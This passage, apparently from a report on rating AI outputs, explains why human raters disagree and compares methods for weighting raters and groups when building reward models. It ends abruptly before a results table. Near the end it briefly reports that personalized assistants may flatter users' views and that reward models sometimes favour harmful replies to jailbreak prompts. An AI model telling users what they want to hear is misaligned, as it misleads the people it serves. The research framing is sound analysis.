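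The 81.8% includes real differences between replies that the physicians agreed about, because the researchers' model had no term for the case itself. When two graders disagree on 22% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, or 0.11. The total variance was 0.18, so disagreement of every kind makes up about 61% of it. By this rough calculation, at least a quarter of the 81.8% reflects agreement about which replies met the physicians' criteria.

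The HealthBench figures are consistent with the differences of outlook that Jafari and colleagues describe, but they don't show how common those differences are. Having the same physicians grade the same items again would help to settle this. If they reversed their own verdicts about 22% of the time, occasion noise alone could explain nearly all the disagreement, whereas a rate of only 5% would mean that most of it came from lasting differences between physicians.

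### What divides raters of everyday replies

Most chatbot replies have nothing to do with suicide or medicine, and disagreements about them are often about style. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several raters had judged the same pairs of replies. Four raters compared each pair in MultiPref, while three to five scored each reply in HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3. Raters favoured different replies in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving out cases where everyone had at most a slight preference.

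The researchers read samples of these divided pairs and sorted the causes into ten types under four headings: an underspecified task, response style, refusals and errors. These were the most common:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| More than one reading of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
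| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

The percentages overlap because disagreement over a pair of replies could have several causes. In one example, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply was an introduction in character, and the other was a database prompt ready for input. Both were sensible readings of the request. Errors are listed as a cause because some raters miss a mistake or think it matters less than others do.

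Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. They didn't ask the raters for their reasons, and they labelled only pairs of replies that raters had disagreed on. Two replies usually differ in length, so an observer can nearly always suggest length as the cause. It would help to know how often replies differed as much in length when everyone agreed. Some raters would also have changed their minds on a second reading, as happened with a quarter of the strong preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

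The way a company asks the question may also affect which outputs raters dispute. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's 2022 data in two ways, at separate times. The students scored each reply from 1 to 5 and chose the better of the two. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. Agreement was similar in the two formats, with weighted kappas of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons. But the students disagreed about different items in each format, and the correlation between the two sets of disagreements was only 0.2. The same student's scores and direct choice matched exactly only 60% of the time.

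Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that disagreement depends more on how researchers set the task than on the items. They may be right, but the students never repeated a task in the same format, so occasion noise could also have moved the disputes from one item to another. The researchers also compared people with small language models, and the items that divided the models overlapped even less with those that divided people. For models of that size, at least, disagreement between AI judges predicts poorly which items human raters will disagree on.

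### What to do about each cause

If a rater fails the checks for carelessness, the company should have someone else redo her recent work, because averaging it with other raters' work would leave her errors in the data.

When raters disagree because context is missing, adding it works if the deployed model will have the same information. Raters for a hospital assistant that can read patients' records should be able to read them too. But if real users will leave out their age, giving it to raters makes them agree about prompts the model won't receive. The company should then ask raters whether the model should have asked for the missing detail.

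An unclear criterion needs rewriting, usually as several narrower ones. The boundaries scale could become three yes-or-no questions: whether the reply says that it comes from an AI, whether it recommends professional care when needed, and whether it avoids making a diagnosis. Raters A and C would probably agree on the first question for almost every reply. They would still disagree about whether a reply needs to say that it comes from an AI, but the company could see that this is a policy question and decide who should answer it.

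Retraining suits raters who misunderstand the scale. A lenient rater can score a few replies that the team has already discussed, and compare her idea of a 3 with theirs. If she understands the scale but is still generous, the company can ask her to compare replies instead of scoring them. Retraining is the wrong response when raters disagree because their outlooks differ. Jafari and colleagues warn that long calibration sessions can make experts conform to the group.

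Adjudication works best when something can settle the dispute, such as a patient's record or a fact that one rater missed. It also makes sense when someone must decide whether to send a borderline reply, although improving the reply is often easier than ruling on it. If nobody has to act on a borderline comparison, the company can record it as a near tie.

When raters disagree because they hold lasting, defensible views, the company should keep their differing scores. Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication can help here, since it would require one expert to give up a clinical philosophy. As Rater B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." The researchers recommend that experts state their outlook before they start, so that the company can store it with each score. They also suggest treating strong disagreement as a reason for more cautious behaviour or human review, for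 example when a user mentions suicide. Someone must still decide whether the assistant says that it is an AI, but the company shouldn't record Rater C's scores as errors.

An explanation of why raters disagree about one model's replies may not hold for a new model. The psychiatrists disagreed more about boundaries in GPT-5's replies than in any other model's, so a company that changes its model should repeat the tests on a sample of the new replies.

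## Weighting raters when a right answer is assumed to exist

Suppose a pharmacist thinks a reply states the wrong dose, while five lay raters think the dose is fine. This dispute has a right answer, unlike one about tone, but the company may have to act before anyone can look it up. A majority vote would favour the lay raters five to one. If the company knows how often each person is right, it can do better by multiplying each person's vote by a number called a rater weight.

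### The best weights for independent raters

Take a choice between two answers that are equally likely beforehand, and let p be a rater's accuracy, the probability that she picks the right one. The odds that her answer is right are p to 1 - p. If raters make their mistakes independently, the company can multiply the odds of everyone on one side and divide by the odds of everyone on the other. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each vote gets the weight

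w = ln(p / (1 - p))

and the side with the larger total wins. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) traces the rule to a 1982 paper by Nitzan and Paroush.

If the pharmacist is right 90% of the time, her weight is 2.20. A lay rater who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.405, so she outvotes five who disagree with her (total weight 2.03) but not six (2.43). When all five disagree with her, the odds in her favour are 9 / 1.5^5, or 1.19, which gives her answer a probability of 0.54. The weighted vote of this panel of six always matches hers, so it is right 90% of the time. A plain majority vote, with a coin toss for ties, would be right only 77% of the time.

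*Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives a short proof that no other weights do better. It pairs every pattern of right and wrong votes with its opposite, such as "only the pharmacist is right" and "only the pharmacist is wrong". Both patterns produce the same split in the votes, so any rule that picks an answer from the votes will be right in one and wrong in the other. The first has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4^5, or 0.92%, and the second 0.1 × 0.6^5, or 0.78%, so picking the pharmacist's answer is more likely to be right. The logarithmic weights favor the more probable pattern in every pair.

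This calculation assumes that the raters err independently. If the five lay raters share one source of error, for example because they all asked the same chatbot, they count as one vote with a weight of 0.405. The probability that the pharmacist's answer is right then rises from 0.54 to 0.86.

The formula also assumes that both answers are equally common. If only 5% of replies contain an error, the company should add ln(0.05/0.95), or -2.94, to the side that reports one. A single objection from the pharmacist then leaves a 32% chance that the reply is wrong, which is still enough reason to look up the dose.

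A single weight for each rater would hide the fact that people can be good at one kind of judgement and bad at another. Anna, the candidate who caught 8 of 10 planted errors and objected to 1 of 10 sound replies, is eight times as likely to object to a faulty reply as to a sound one, so her objection has a weight of 2.08. Ben caught 9 errors but objected to 6 sound replies, so his objection has a weight of 0.41. Their approvals, however, have almost equal weights, 1.50 for Anna and 1.39 for Ben.

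In practice, the company can only estimate these accuracies. A rater who gets 8 of 10 test questions right could deserve a weight anywhere from about 0 to 2.75. With 80 right out of 100, the range narrows to about 0.9 to 1.9. A perfect score would produce an infinite weight, so a common remedy is to add one success and one failure to every rater's record. A score of 10 out of 10 then becomes 11 out of 12, which gives a weight of 2.40.

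### Weights from questions with known answers

The most direct way to find out how accurate raters are is to ask them questions whose answers the company knows and they don't. Planted errors test yes-or-no judgements this way. For numerical estimates, the best-known method is Roger Cooke's classical model, which organisations have used for decades to estimate quantities that nobody can yet measure, such as future sea-level rise.

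Experts give ranges for the quantities being estimated and for a set of calibration questions from their own field. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, is roughly the chance that an expert whose stated probabilities were correct would do at least this badly. If an expert gives ten ranges, each with a stated 90% chance of containing the true value, about one true value should fall outside its range. At least two would do so 26% of the time, at least four 1.3% of the time, and at least seven about nine times in a million.

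The other score, information, rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can capture the true value by giving a very wide one. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight. Statistical accuracy affects the weights more than information does because it varies much more between experts. In a typical study, the best expert's statistical accuracy was 890,000 times the worst expert's.

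Colson and Cooke tested the model on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weights did better than equal weights in all but one study. To test the weights on new questions, Colson and Cooke set them with 80% of the questions and scored the combined estimates on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies.

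Performance-weighted estimates scored higher overall than equally weighted ones because their ranges were narrower. On new questions, they were twice as informative but only about 75% as statistically accurate, and the overall score multiplies the two measures. A company that wants to avoid missing a dangerous dose may still prefer the wider, safer ranges that equal weights produce.

Critics have questioned the model's record from the start. Performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies up to 2006, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used the model's own formula and the same questions that had set the weights. Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recomputed the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.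 Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question biases the test. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and the record shows equal numbers of heads and tails. Both experts deserve the same weight, and together they predict 50%. If the tester removes one tail, the remaining record favours the first expert by four to one, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the weights always favour the expert who gave the removed result a lower probability. This is a fair objection to Clemen's test, although Cooke is defending his own model.

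The objection that there are too few calibration questions is harder to answer. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Bolger and Rowe argued that ten questions are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The problem is worse when the questions are related, because an expert who misjudges one is likely to misjudge the others. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence.

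A company may gain more by asking raters how sure they are than by weighting their answers. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the data to 530 experts and compared the best guesses produced by different ways of combining their answers. Combining the experts' whole ranges with equal weights was a 46% improvement over combining their single best guesses. Weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 65%.

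*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) also applies Cooke's weights to panels of language models. Equal weights were competitive when every model was strong but became fragile when unreliable models joined. The same is likely true of people, so a company that has tested its pharmacists carefully has less to gain from weights than one that takes ratings from anyone who signs up.

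### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Some questions are asked only once, of people with no track record. For these, *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give it. The company then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people chose than the group predicted.

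One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes. In a simplified model, 200 of 300 people say yes and expect 86% of the group to agree. The other 100 know the answer is no but realise that many people don't, so they expect 71% to say yes. The average prediction is 81%, but only 67% say yes. The correct answer, "no", is therefore "surprisingly popular", meaning that more people give it than the group predicted.

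Asking people how confident they are would not have helped. Prelec and colleagues construct a second case, about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, in which 67% again vote yes and confidence on each side is the same. The group predicts that only 42% will vote yes, so "yes" is surprisingly popular, and it is also correct. A rule that uses only votes and confidence would give the same answer in both cases, so it could not get both right.

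Across 490 real questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. Art prices illustrate why a minority's answer should sometimes be chosen. Most art is cheap, so people who don't recognise a work sensibly guess low, and a majority vote counts that same background knowledge once for every voter. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

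Errors fell by 48% on questions about capitals, but by only 14% on general knowledge questions. Participants in that study, recruited on Mechanical Turk, mostly predicted splits between 40% and 60%, so there were few surprises to find.

The rule could suit a panel of pharmacists judging a dose that a regulator has just changed. Those who have read the announcement will expect that many colleagues haven't. But the rule can't help if nobody has read it, or if those who have assume that everyone else has too. The rule also gets unwieldy when raters rank several replies, because five replies have 120 possible orders and raters would have to predict how common each one is. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) develops a version that works with partial rankings and predictions.

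### Weights learned from agreement

Many rating projects have no planted errors or predictions, only several people's answers about the same outputs. How often each person agrees with the rest is some guide to whom to trust, but it understates the differences between them. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) considers judges who estimate an expert's competence from how often they expect to agree with that expert. If their errors are independent, a judge who is right 60% of the time will agree with a 90% expert on 58% of questions and with another 60% judge on 52%, so the expert will look only slightly better to that judge than the other 60% judge does.

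In 1979 Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published what is still the standard method for weighting raters. It starts from provisional answers, uses them to estimate each rater's accuracy, uses those accuracies to improve the answers, and repeats. Here is a simplified round with three raters and four items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | A | B | B |
| Rater 2 | A | A | B | A |
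| Rater 3 | B | A | A | A |
| Majority | A | A | B | A |

Rater 1 agrees with the majority on three of the four items, rater 2 on all four and rater 3 on two. Adding one success and one failure to each rater's count gives accuracies of 4/6, 5/6 and 3/6, so their odds of being right are 2, 5 and 1. On item 4, raters 2 and 3 say A and rater 1 says B. The odds for A are therefore 5 × 1 / 2, or 2.5, which is a probability of 0.71.

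Further rounds change the answer. In the first round, rater 2 got full credit for item 4 because she voted with the majority, which was treated as the truth. Now that A is only 71% likely, her accuracy falls to 0.74. Rater 3's accuracy falls to 0.47, worse than a coin toss, so his vote for A starts to count slightly against it. The probability of A drops to 0.55 in the second round and 0.46 in the third, which reverses the majority's answer. Four items are too few for a reliable result, but the example shows that the method can overrule a majority vote and that its results depend heavily on small differences when data are scarce.

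The full method replaces the single accuracy with a table for each rater, giving the probability of each answer she might give for each possible truth. It would record that Ben often objects to sound replies but rarely approves faulty ones. The probability that the true answer to an item is t is then proportional to

(how common t is) × (the probability, for each rater, of the answer she gave if t is true)

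with the last part multiplied over all the raters who judged the item. Each round makes the observed answers at least as probable as before, but the process can settle on a solution that is not the best one.

Agreement among raters sometimes can't show how attentive they are. Cai and Li infer chatbot users' attentiveness from how often they prefer the stronger of two models. If users pick the stronger model 60% of the time, they may be fully attentive and the model better in 60% of comparisons, or they may be only 20% attentive and the model better in all of them. The data would look the same in both cases. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few tens of comparisons to find out how much better the model is. But if its true win rate is 70%, an estimate from 30 comparisons could easily fall anywhere from 54% to 86%, so several hundred would be safer.

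### Learning reliability while training

Dawid and Skene's method needs several answers for each item, but projects with little money often collect only one. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, get round this by estimating raters' reliability while they train a language model on the ratings. They treat each answer as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

P(rater gives answer y) = a × P_model(y) + (1 - a)/K

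Here *a* is the rater's reliability, from 0 to 1, and *K* is the number of possible answers. Suppose there are four possible answers, and the model gives the rater's answer a probability of only 5%. The formula gives that answer a probability of 0.07 if *a* is 0.9, and 0.23 if *a* is 0.1. Because the answer is more probable when *a* is low, training lowers the rater's *a*, and her later answers then change the model less.

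The researchers tested REALM on real ratings from raters of uneven quality, using three datasets that covered personal attacks, toxic comments and film reviews. REALM beat the best alternative in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 percentage points on average. The average gain was 4.2 points when each item had only one rating, and 1.6 points when every item kept all its ratings so that Dawid and Skene's method could be included in the comparison.

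The quality of these raters varied unusually widely because the researchers had deliberately combined those who agreed most and least with the answer key. As a control, they used a dataset about emotions in Reddit comments, labelled by trained raters whose quality varied little. On that dataset, REALM scored between 0.2 points below and 0.4 points above the best alternative, so a company with well-chosen raters would probably gain little from it.

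REALM has more trouble estimating reliability when there are only two answers, because a random guess is right half the time and harder to distinguish from knowledge. In a simulation on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, REALM gave a rater who was right 90% of the time an a of 0.28, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 64%. It still ranked the raters correctly, and two of the three real datasets where it did well also had two answers. But on PIQA it worked only when the researchers let the reliability estimates change quickly during training. Comparing two replies is also a two-way choice, so this setting is worth checking before using REALM for such comparisons. The method can't handle corrections or other free text, and the researchers tried it only on models of up to 780 million parameters.

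A single weight for each rater may also be too coarse. Liu and colleagues note of similar methods for comparisons that the same rater can be highly reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. For example, a pharmacist's weight on questions about doses is weak evidence of how well she judges a reply to someone who is grieving.

### Weighting comparisons instead of raters

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's method to comparisons of chatbot replies. Its approach, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), starts by estimating whether the first reply is better, the second is better, or the two are tied, and drops the ties. Each rater gets a reliability score q, her average accuracy across these three possible true answers.

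RGPO then measures how far the reliable raters agree about a comparison. Leaving out those who called it a tie, let P be the share of the total q that belongs to raters who preferred the first reply. The agreement score s and the weight of the comparison are

s = 1 + P × log2(P) + (1 - P) × log2(1 - P)

weight = (tanh(s/λ) + 1) / 2

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from zero, and λ is a constant that the researchers usually set to 1. The comparison's effect on DPO training is multiplied by this weight. For five equally reliable raters, the formula gives:

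| Votes | Agreement score s | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 5 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The weight of a comparison can't fall below 0.5, because the agreement score s is never negative and tanh(s/λ) is therefore at least 0. Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe the weight of a contentious comparison as minimal. The weight also can't exceed 1, so no choice of λ makes a unanimous comparison count more than twice as much as an evenly split one. When four raters split two to two over lists of ways to keep food warm, RGPO labeled one list the winner and would still have trained on the comparison with a weight of about 0.5.

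The scores for individual raters also leave poor raters with substantial weight. Someone who answered at random would have a q of about 1/3 and count half as much as a rater with a q of 2/3, whereas the logarithmic weights would give random answers no weight.

Even so, RGPO raised the score in 32 of 36 comparisons on automatic benchmarks, and 15 of these gains were statistically significant. The researchers trained two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with DPO and two related methods on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

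Most of that gain doesn't come from the weights, since the Arena-Hard score still reached 45.4% without them. The estimated preferences seem to matter more. They differ from a simple vote mainly in producing more ties, 29% of MultiPref's comparisons instead of 12%. When the researchers used s itself as the weight, which gave an even split zero weight, Llama did no better on AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark, than with ordinary DPO. This may be partly because smaller weights also weaken training overall.

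HelpSteer2 gives another reason to doubt that RGPO works by identifying good raters. The dataset doesn't record who gave each rating, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone listed first as one rater, everyone listed second as another, and so on. They argue that these stand-ins differ systematically, but each stand-in mixes several people, so it can't show which of them is careful. The gains on HelpSteer2 are better evidence for removing close calls than for identifying good raters. MultiPref does identify raters, but its lowest reliability scores belonged mainly to people who had judged very few items, so those scores reflected a lack of data as much as poor judgement.

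RGPO also assumes that each comparison has a true preference behind it. That assumption is doubtful when raters disagree about length, format or taste, as they often did in these two datasets. Weighting also can't recover a preference from a careless rating. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that before combining ratings, researchers should ask whether the raters had a preference at all.

### When most raters share a mistake

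Methods that learn from agreement fail most seriously when the majority makes the same mistake. Suppose three lay raters and two pharmacists judge 100 replies about medicines. All five approve the 70 sound replies. The other 30 are fluent but wrong, and the lay raters approve all of them, while both pharmacists object.

The majority approves all 100 replies. Measured against the majority, the lay raters are right every time and the pharmacists 70% of the time. Adding one success and one failure to each rater's record gives each lay rater a weight of 4.62 and each pharmacist 0.83. On a disputed reply, the lay raters' combined weight is 13.85 and the pharmacists' is 1.66, so the method puts the probability that the pharmacists are right at about five in a million. Keeping a separate table for each kind of mistake doesn't help, because it records the pharmacists as often objecting to sound replies.

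A simple majority vote would also get the thirty replies wrong, but its three-to-two split might prompt someone to look again, whereas the weighted result looks almost certain.

Ghiasvand and colleagues produced a similar failure on PIQA with one simulated rater who was right 90% of the time and two who were right only 10% of the time. Each question has two possible answers, so the two bad raters are far worse than random, and both give the wrong answer to 81% of the questions. A model trained on labels from Dawid and Skene's method scored 35%, below the 50% expected from guessing. REALM scored 65%, close to the 68% of a model trained on the correct answers, probably because the language model had already learned enough about the subject to assign low probability to the two bad raters' answers. That protection would be weaker if the model shared the raters' bias, such as a preference for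 fluent text.

Adding a few known answers may not be enough for the pharmacists' judgments to prevail. If the company plants 20 errors of the same fluent kind and the lay raters miss them all, the first round still puts the lay raters' accuracy at 83% and the pharmacists' at 75%. On the thirty disputed replies, the estimated chance that the pharmacists are right rises only to 7%, because the company still scores raters on most replies by whether they agree with the mistaken majority. It should instead estimate accuracy from the known answers alone. These would show that the lay raters approve fluent replies whether they are right or wrong, so their approval of such a reply is no evidence that it is correct.

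### Testing a weighting scheme

Equal weights are a sensible default, and another scheme should replace them only if it performs better on answers that weren't used to set its weights. The company can randomly divide its planted errors and an equal number of sound replies into two halves, estimate the weights from one half, and compare the weighted and unweighted verdicts on the other. It should count missed errors and false alarms separately, since a scheme can reduce one by increasing the other.

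The two methods will agree on most replies, so only the replies on which they differ can show which is better. If they differ on 20 replies and the weighted verdict is right on 14, the result is not very convincing, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 12% of the time. With 28 out of 40, that probability falls below 2%. A company may need several hundred test replies to find 40 on which the methods differ.

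The company can look for shared mistakes by checking how often raters miss the same planted errors. If two raters each miss 20% of the errors independently, about 4% should get past both. If 15% get past both, their agreement that a reply is safe is much weaker evidence than two independent approvals. The simplest correction is to treat the pair as one rater and measure how often a reply is sound when both approve it.

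Planted errors will not expose a bias that the people who planted them also have. Someone with no stake in the scheme should therefore read a sample of replies on which two or more low-weighted raters agreed with each other against the majority. In the example above, that reader would quickly notice the two pharmacists' shared objections. Replies later found to be faulty provide another test.

Shuffling the raters' names is another useful check. The company reassigns the answers to each reply at random among the people who judged it, then runs the whole method again. If the scheme still beats equal weights by the same margin, its advantage doesn't come from knowing who is reliable. It may come from discarding close calls, which the company can do more simply, without estimating anyone's reliability.

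Finally, the company should remove each rater in turn and see how many verdicts change. If removing one pharmacist reverses a tenth of them, she is effectively making those decisions alone, and an undetected gap in her knowledge would directly affect the results. Limiting the largest weight reduces that risk. New raters can start with the average weight for their group and move away from it as they answer more test questions, so that luck on the first ten doesn't give anyone too much influence over the panel.

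## Weighting groups when there is no single right answer

An accuracy weight is based on how often a rater gives the right answer. If 60% of a health assistant's users want blunt replies and 40% want gentle ones, neither group is wrong, so there are no errors to count. Dawid and Skene's method would still produce weights, but it would treat the 40% as unreliable for disagreeing with the majority. The company has to decide whose judgement should count and how much, and pooling all the ratings without weights is one way of deciding.

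### What pooling does

Suppose raters compare three replies, A, B and C, and judge every pair equally often. Of the raters, 60% rank the replies A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each reply wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

A reward model fitted to all these comparisons gives B the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. With the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and -1.24 for C. These scores imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. A model that gives each reply a single score can't match all three percentages, and the fit raises B's score because every rater prefers B to C.

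*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that pooled comparisons rank replies by their average win rate, given unlimited data, equal sampling of pairs and a separate score for each reply. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, an old voting rule. A real reward model has to score all replies with the same parameters, which can cause worse failures. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of later research, describes a proof that some reward models can rank one reply below another even if every rater prefers the first.

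B could be the right choice, since every rater ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable replies, and that critics say it favours bland ones. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with five people choosing a colour, and calls the result counterintuitive.

The influence of C, which nobody ranks first, is harder to defend. Without C, A would win. A would also win if the company added a paraphrase of A that everyone liked slightly less, since A would then win 73% of its comparisons and B only 60%. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), DPO also depends on which replies raters compare, and collecting more data doesn't help. One remedy is to give less weight to replies that closely resemble others, but someone has to decide what counts as close.

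Raters can also exploit the rule. If A's supporters falsely rank B last, A's average win rate stays at 60% while B's falls to 40%, so A comes first.

Developers often take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model. This ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win, so it picks A in the 60/40 example. But majority preferences can form a cycle, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even when every rater is consistent. A maximal lottery then chooses at random among the replies in the cycle, with probabilities set so that no other mixture would beat it on average. The 60/40 example has no cycle, so the lottery always picks A.

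None of these rules considers how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose including the information leaves each of the 80% who don't need it 1 point worse off and each of the other 20% 50 points better off. The average gain is 9.2 points, yet 80% of the comparisons go against including it.

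One comparison from each rater can't show whether everyone is nearly indifferent or two equal camps strongly disagree. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to tell these cases apart, under certain assumptions. A company should therefore have each person judge several pairs and record who gave which answer.

### Population weights

Population weights correct for a sample that doesn't match the people it should represent. A rater's weight is her group's share of the population divided by its share of the raters. If a group makes up 40% of users but only 10 of 100 raters, each of those 10 gets a weight of 0.40/0.10, or 4, and each of the other 90 gets 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67. The company multiplies each comparison's effect on the reward model by the rater's weight.

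Suppose the ten rank the replies B, C, A and the ninety rank them A, B, C. Without weights, A wins 90% of its comparisons and B wins 55%. Weights that restore the population's 60/40 split put B first again. The weights change how much each group counts, but the reward model still ranks replies by their average win rate.

Unequal weights also make the result less certain. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted raters who would give the same precision, is

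(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose a group should count for 40% of the result but supplies only 10 of the 100 raters. Each of the ten then gets a weight of 4, and each of the other 90 gets a weight of 0.667. The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which is 100² / (10 × 16 + 90 × 0.444), or 50. The margin of error for a percentage near 50 rises from about 10 points to 14, and one person in the small group can move the result by 4 points. Recruiting 40 of the 100 raters from that group would avoid the problem. Weighting also can't correct the result if the ten differ from the rest of their group, for example because they all do paid surveys.

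The company also has to choose which population the weighted sample should represent. About a third of the participants in OpenAI's 2025 survey on model behaviour lived in the United States. That share is far too high for a sample of the world but might suit a product with mostly American users. Raters who only apply company policy need no population weights. Coyne thinks group weights may be appropriate when raters supply evidence about a community or have authority to decide for it.

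Published papers often don't report enough to judge whether a sample was large enough to weight. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) found that only 29 of 94 papers reported the number of raters, and that number was usually below 100.

### Other ways to divide influence

In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, the developer specifies who should decide. A company might choose a jury of six patients, four carers and two nurses. A model trained on individual raters' judgements then predicts how such jurors would judge a new reply. The company can change the jury and see whether the verdict changes, which makes its choice easy to inspect. But it can also try several juries and pick the one that gives the verdict it wanted. The jurors are also simulated, and the predictions will probably be least accurate for groups with few raters in the data.

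Another rule chooses the reply whose lowest group rating is highest. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) contrasts majority voting with the philosopher John Rawls's argument for giving priority to the worst-off. Suppose 90% of users rate one reply 9 out of 10 and a second reply 6, while the other 10% rate them 3 and 5. The first reply has the higher average, 8.4 against 5.9, but the rule picks the second because its lowest group rating is 5, compared with 3 for the first.

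Choosing the output that the worst-off group rates highest protects a minority that would lose every vote. It can also lower nine people's ratings by 3 points each to raise one person's by 2. The rule treats a 5 as meaning the same in every group, so a group that rates everything harshly would control most decisions. Small groups also have the noisiest averages, so one may look worst off by chance.

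*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) has a weaker goal, which is to avoid any result that could be improved for one group without making another worse off. That would exclude C in the earlier example, since everyone prefers B to C, but it would allow either A or B.

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, rewards agreement among people who usually disagree. Users rate notes that others have attached to misleading posts. In simplified form, the system predicts each rating as

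overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The rule estimates raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, so nobody has to state their politics. If only one side likes a note, the rule attributes most of that support to shared viewpoint, and the note's estimated helpfulness stays low. Suppose 80 raters lean one way and 20 the other. A note that pleases 75 of the 80 and 2 of the 20 gets 77 votes. A note that pleases 45 of the 80 and 12 of the 20 gets 57, but a rule of this kind would favour it because it has majority support on both sides.

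A company could use such a rule for an assistant's replies on political subjects. However, the two sides can agree on something false, and on some questions no reply will please both. Community Notes can then leave a post without a note, but an assistant still has to answer.

A reward model can also predict the whole range of opinion. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's 2022 data, pooling comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness without labelling which was which. They then tested the model on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of the jailbreaks. A model that predicted a range of scores did so for 13%, using the bottom of each reply's range as its score. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

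The improvement came from judging replies cautiously. When the researchers used the middle of the predicted range instead, the harmful reply won 32% of the time, more often than with the ordinary model. A range of scores shows that people disagree, but the company still needs a rule for choosing a reply. In *Group Distributional Preference Optimization*, the model first predicts how widely people hold each belief and then writes a reply that fits one of those beliefs. That would suit a question about what people think, but a user who wants advice usually needs a single recommendation.

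Finally, the assistant can give different users different replies. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, developed reward models that adapt to individual preferences because averaging served some subgroups badly. Personalization works well for tone and length but is riskier for opinions, since an assistant that has learned a user's politics may tell them what they want to hear. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) found that models aligned with different groups differed in how much they validated users. Personalization also can't resolve disputes about replies that affect people other than the user, such as advice on how to treat an employee.

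In the example with 60% ranking A, B, C and 40% ranking B, C, A, the rules give these results:

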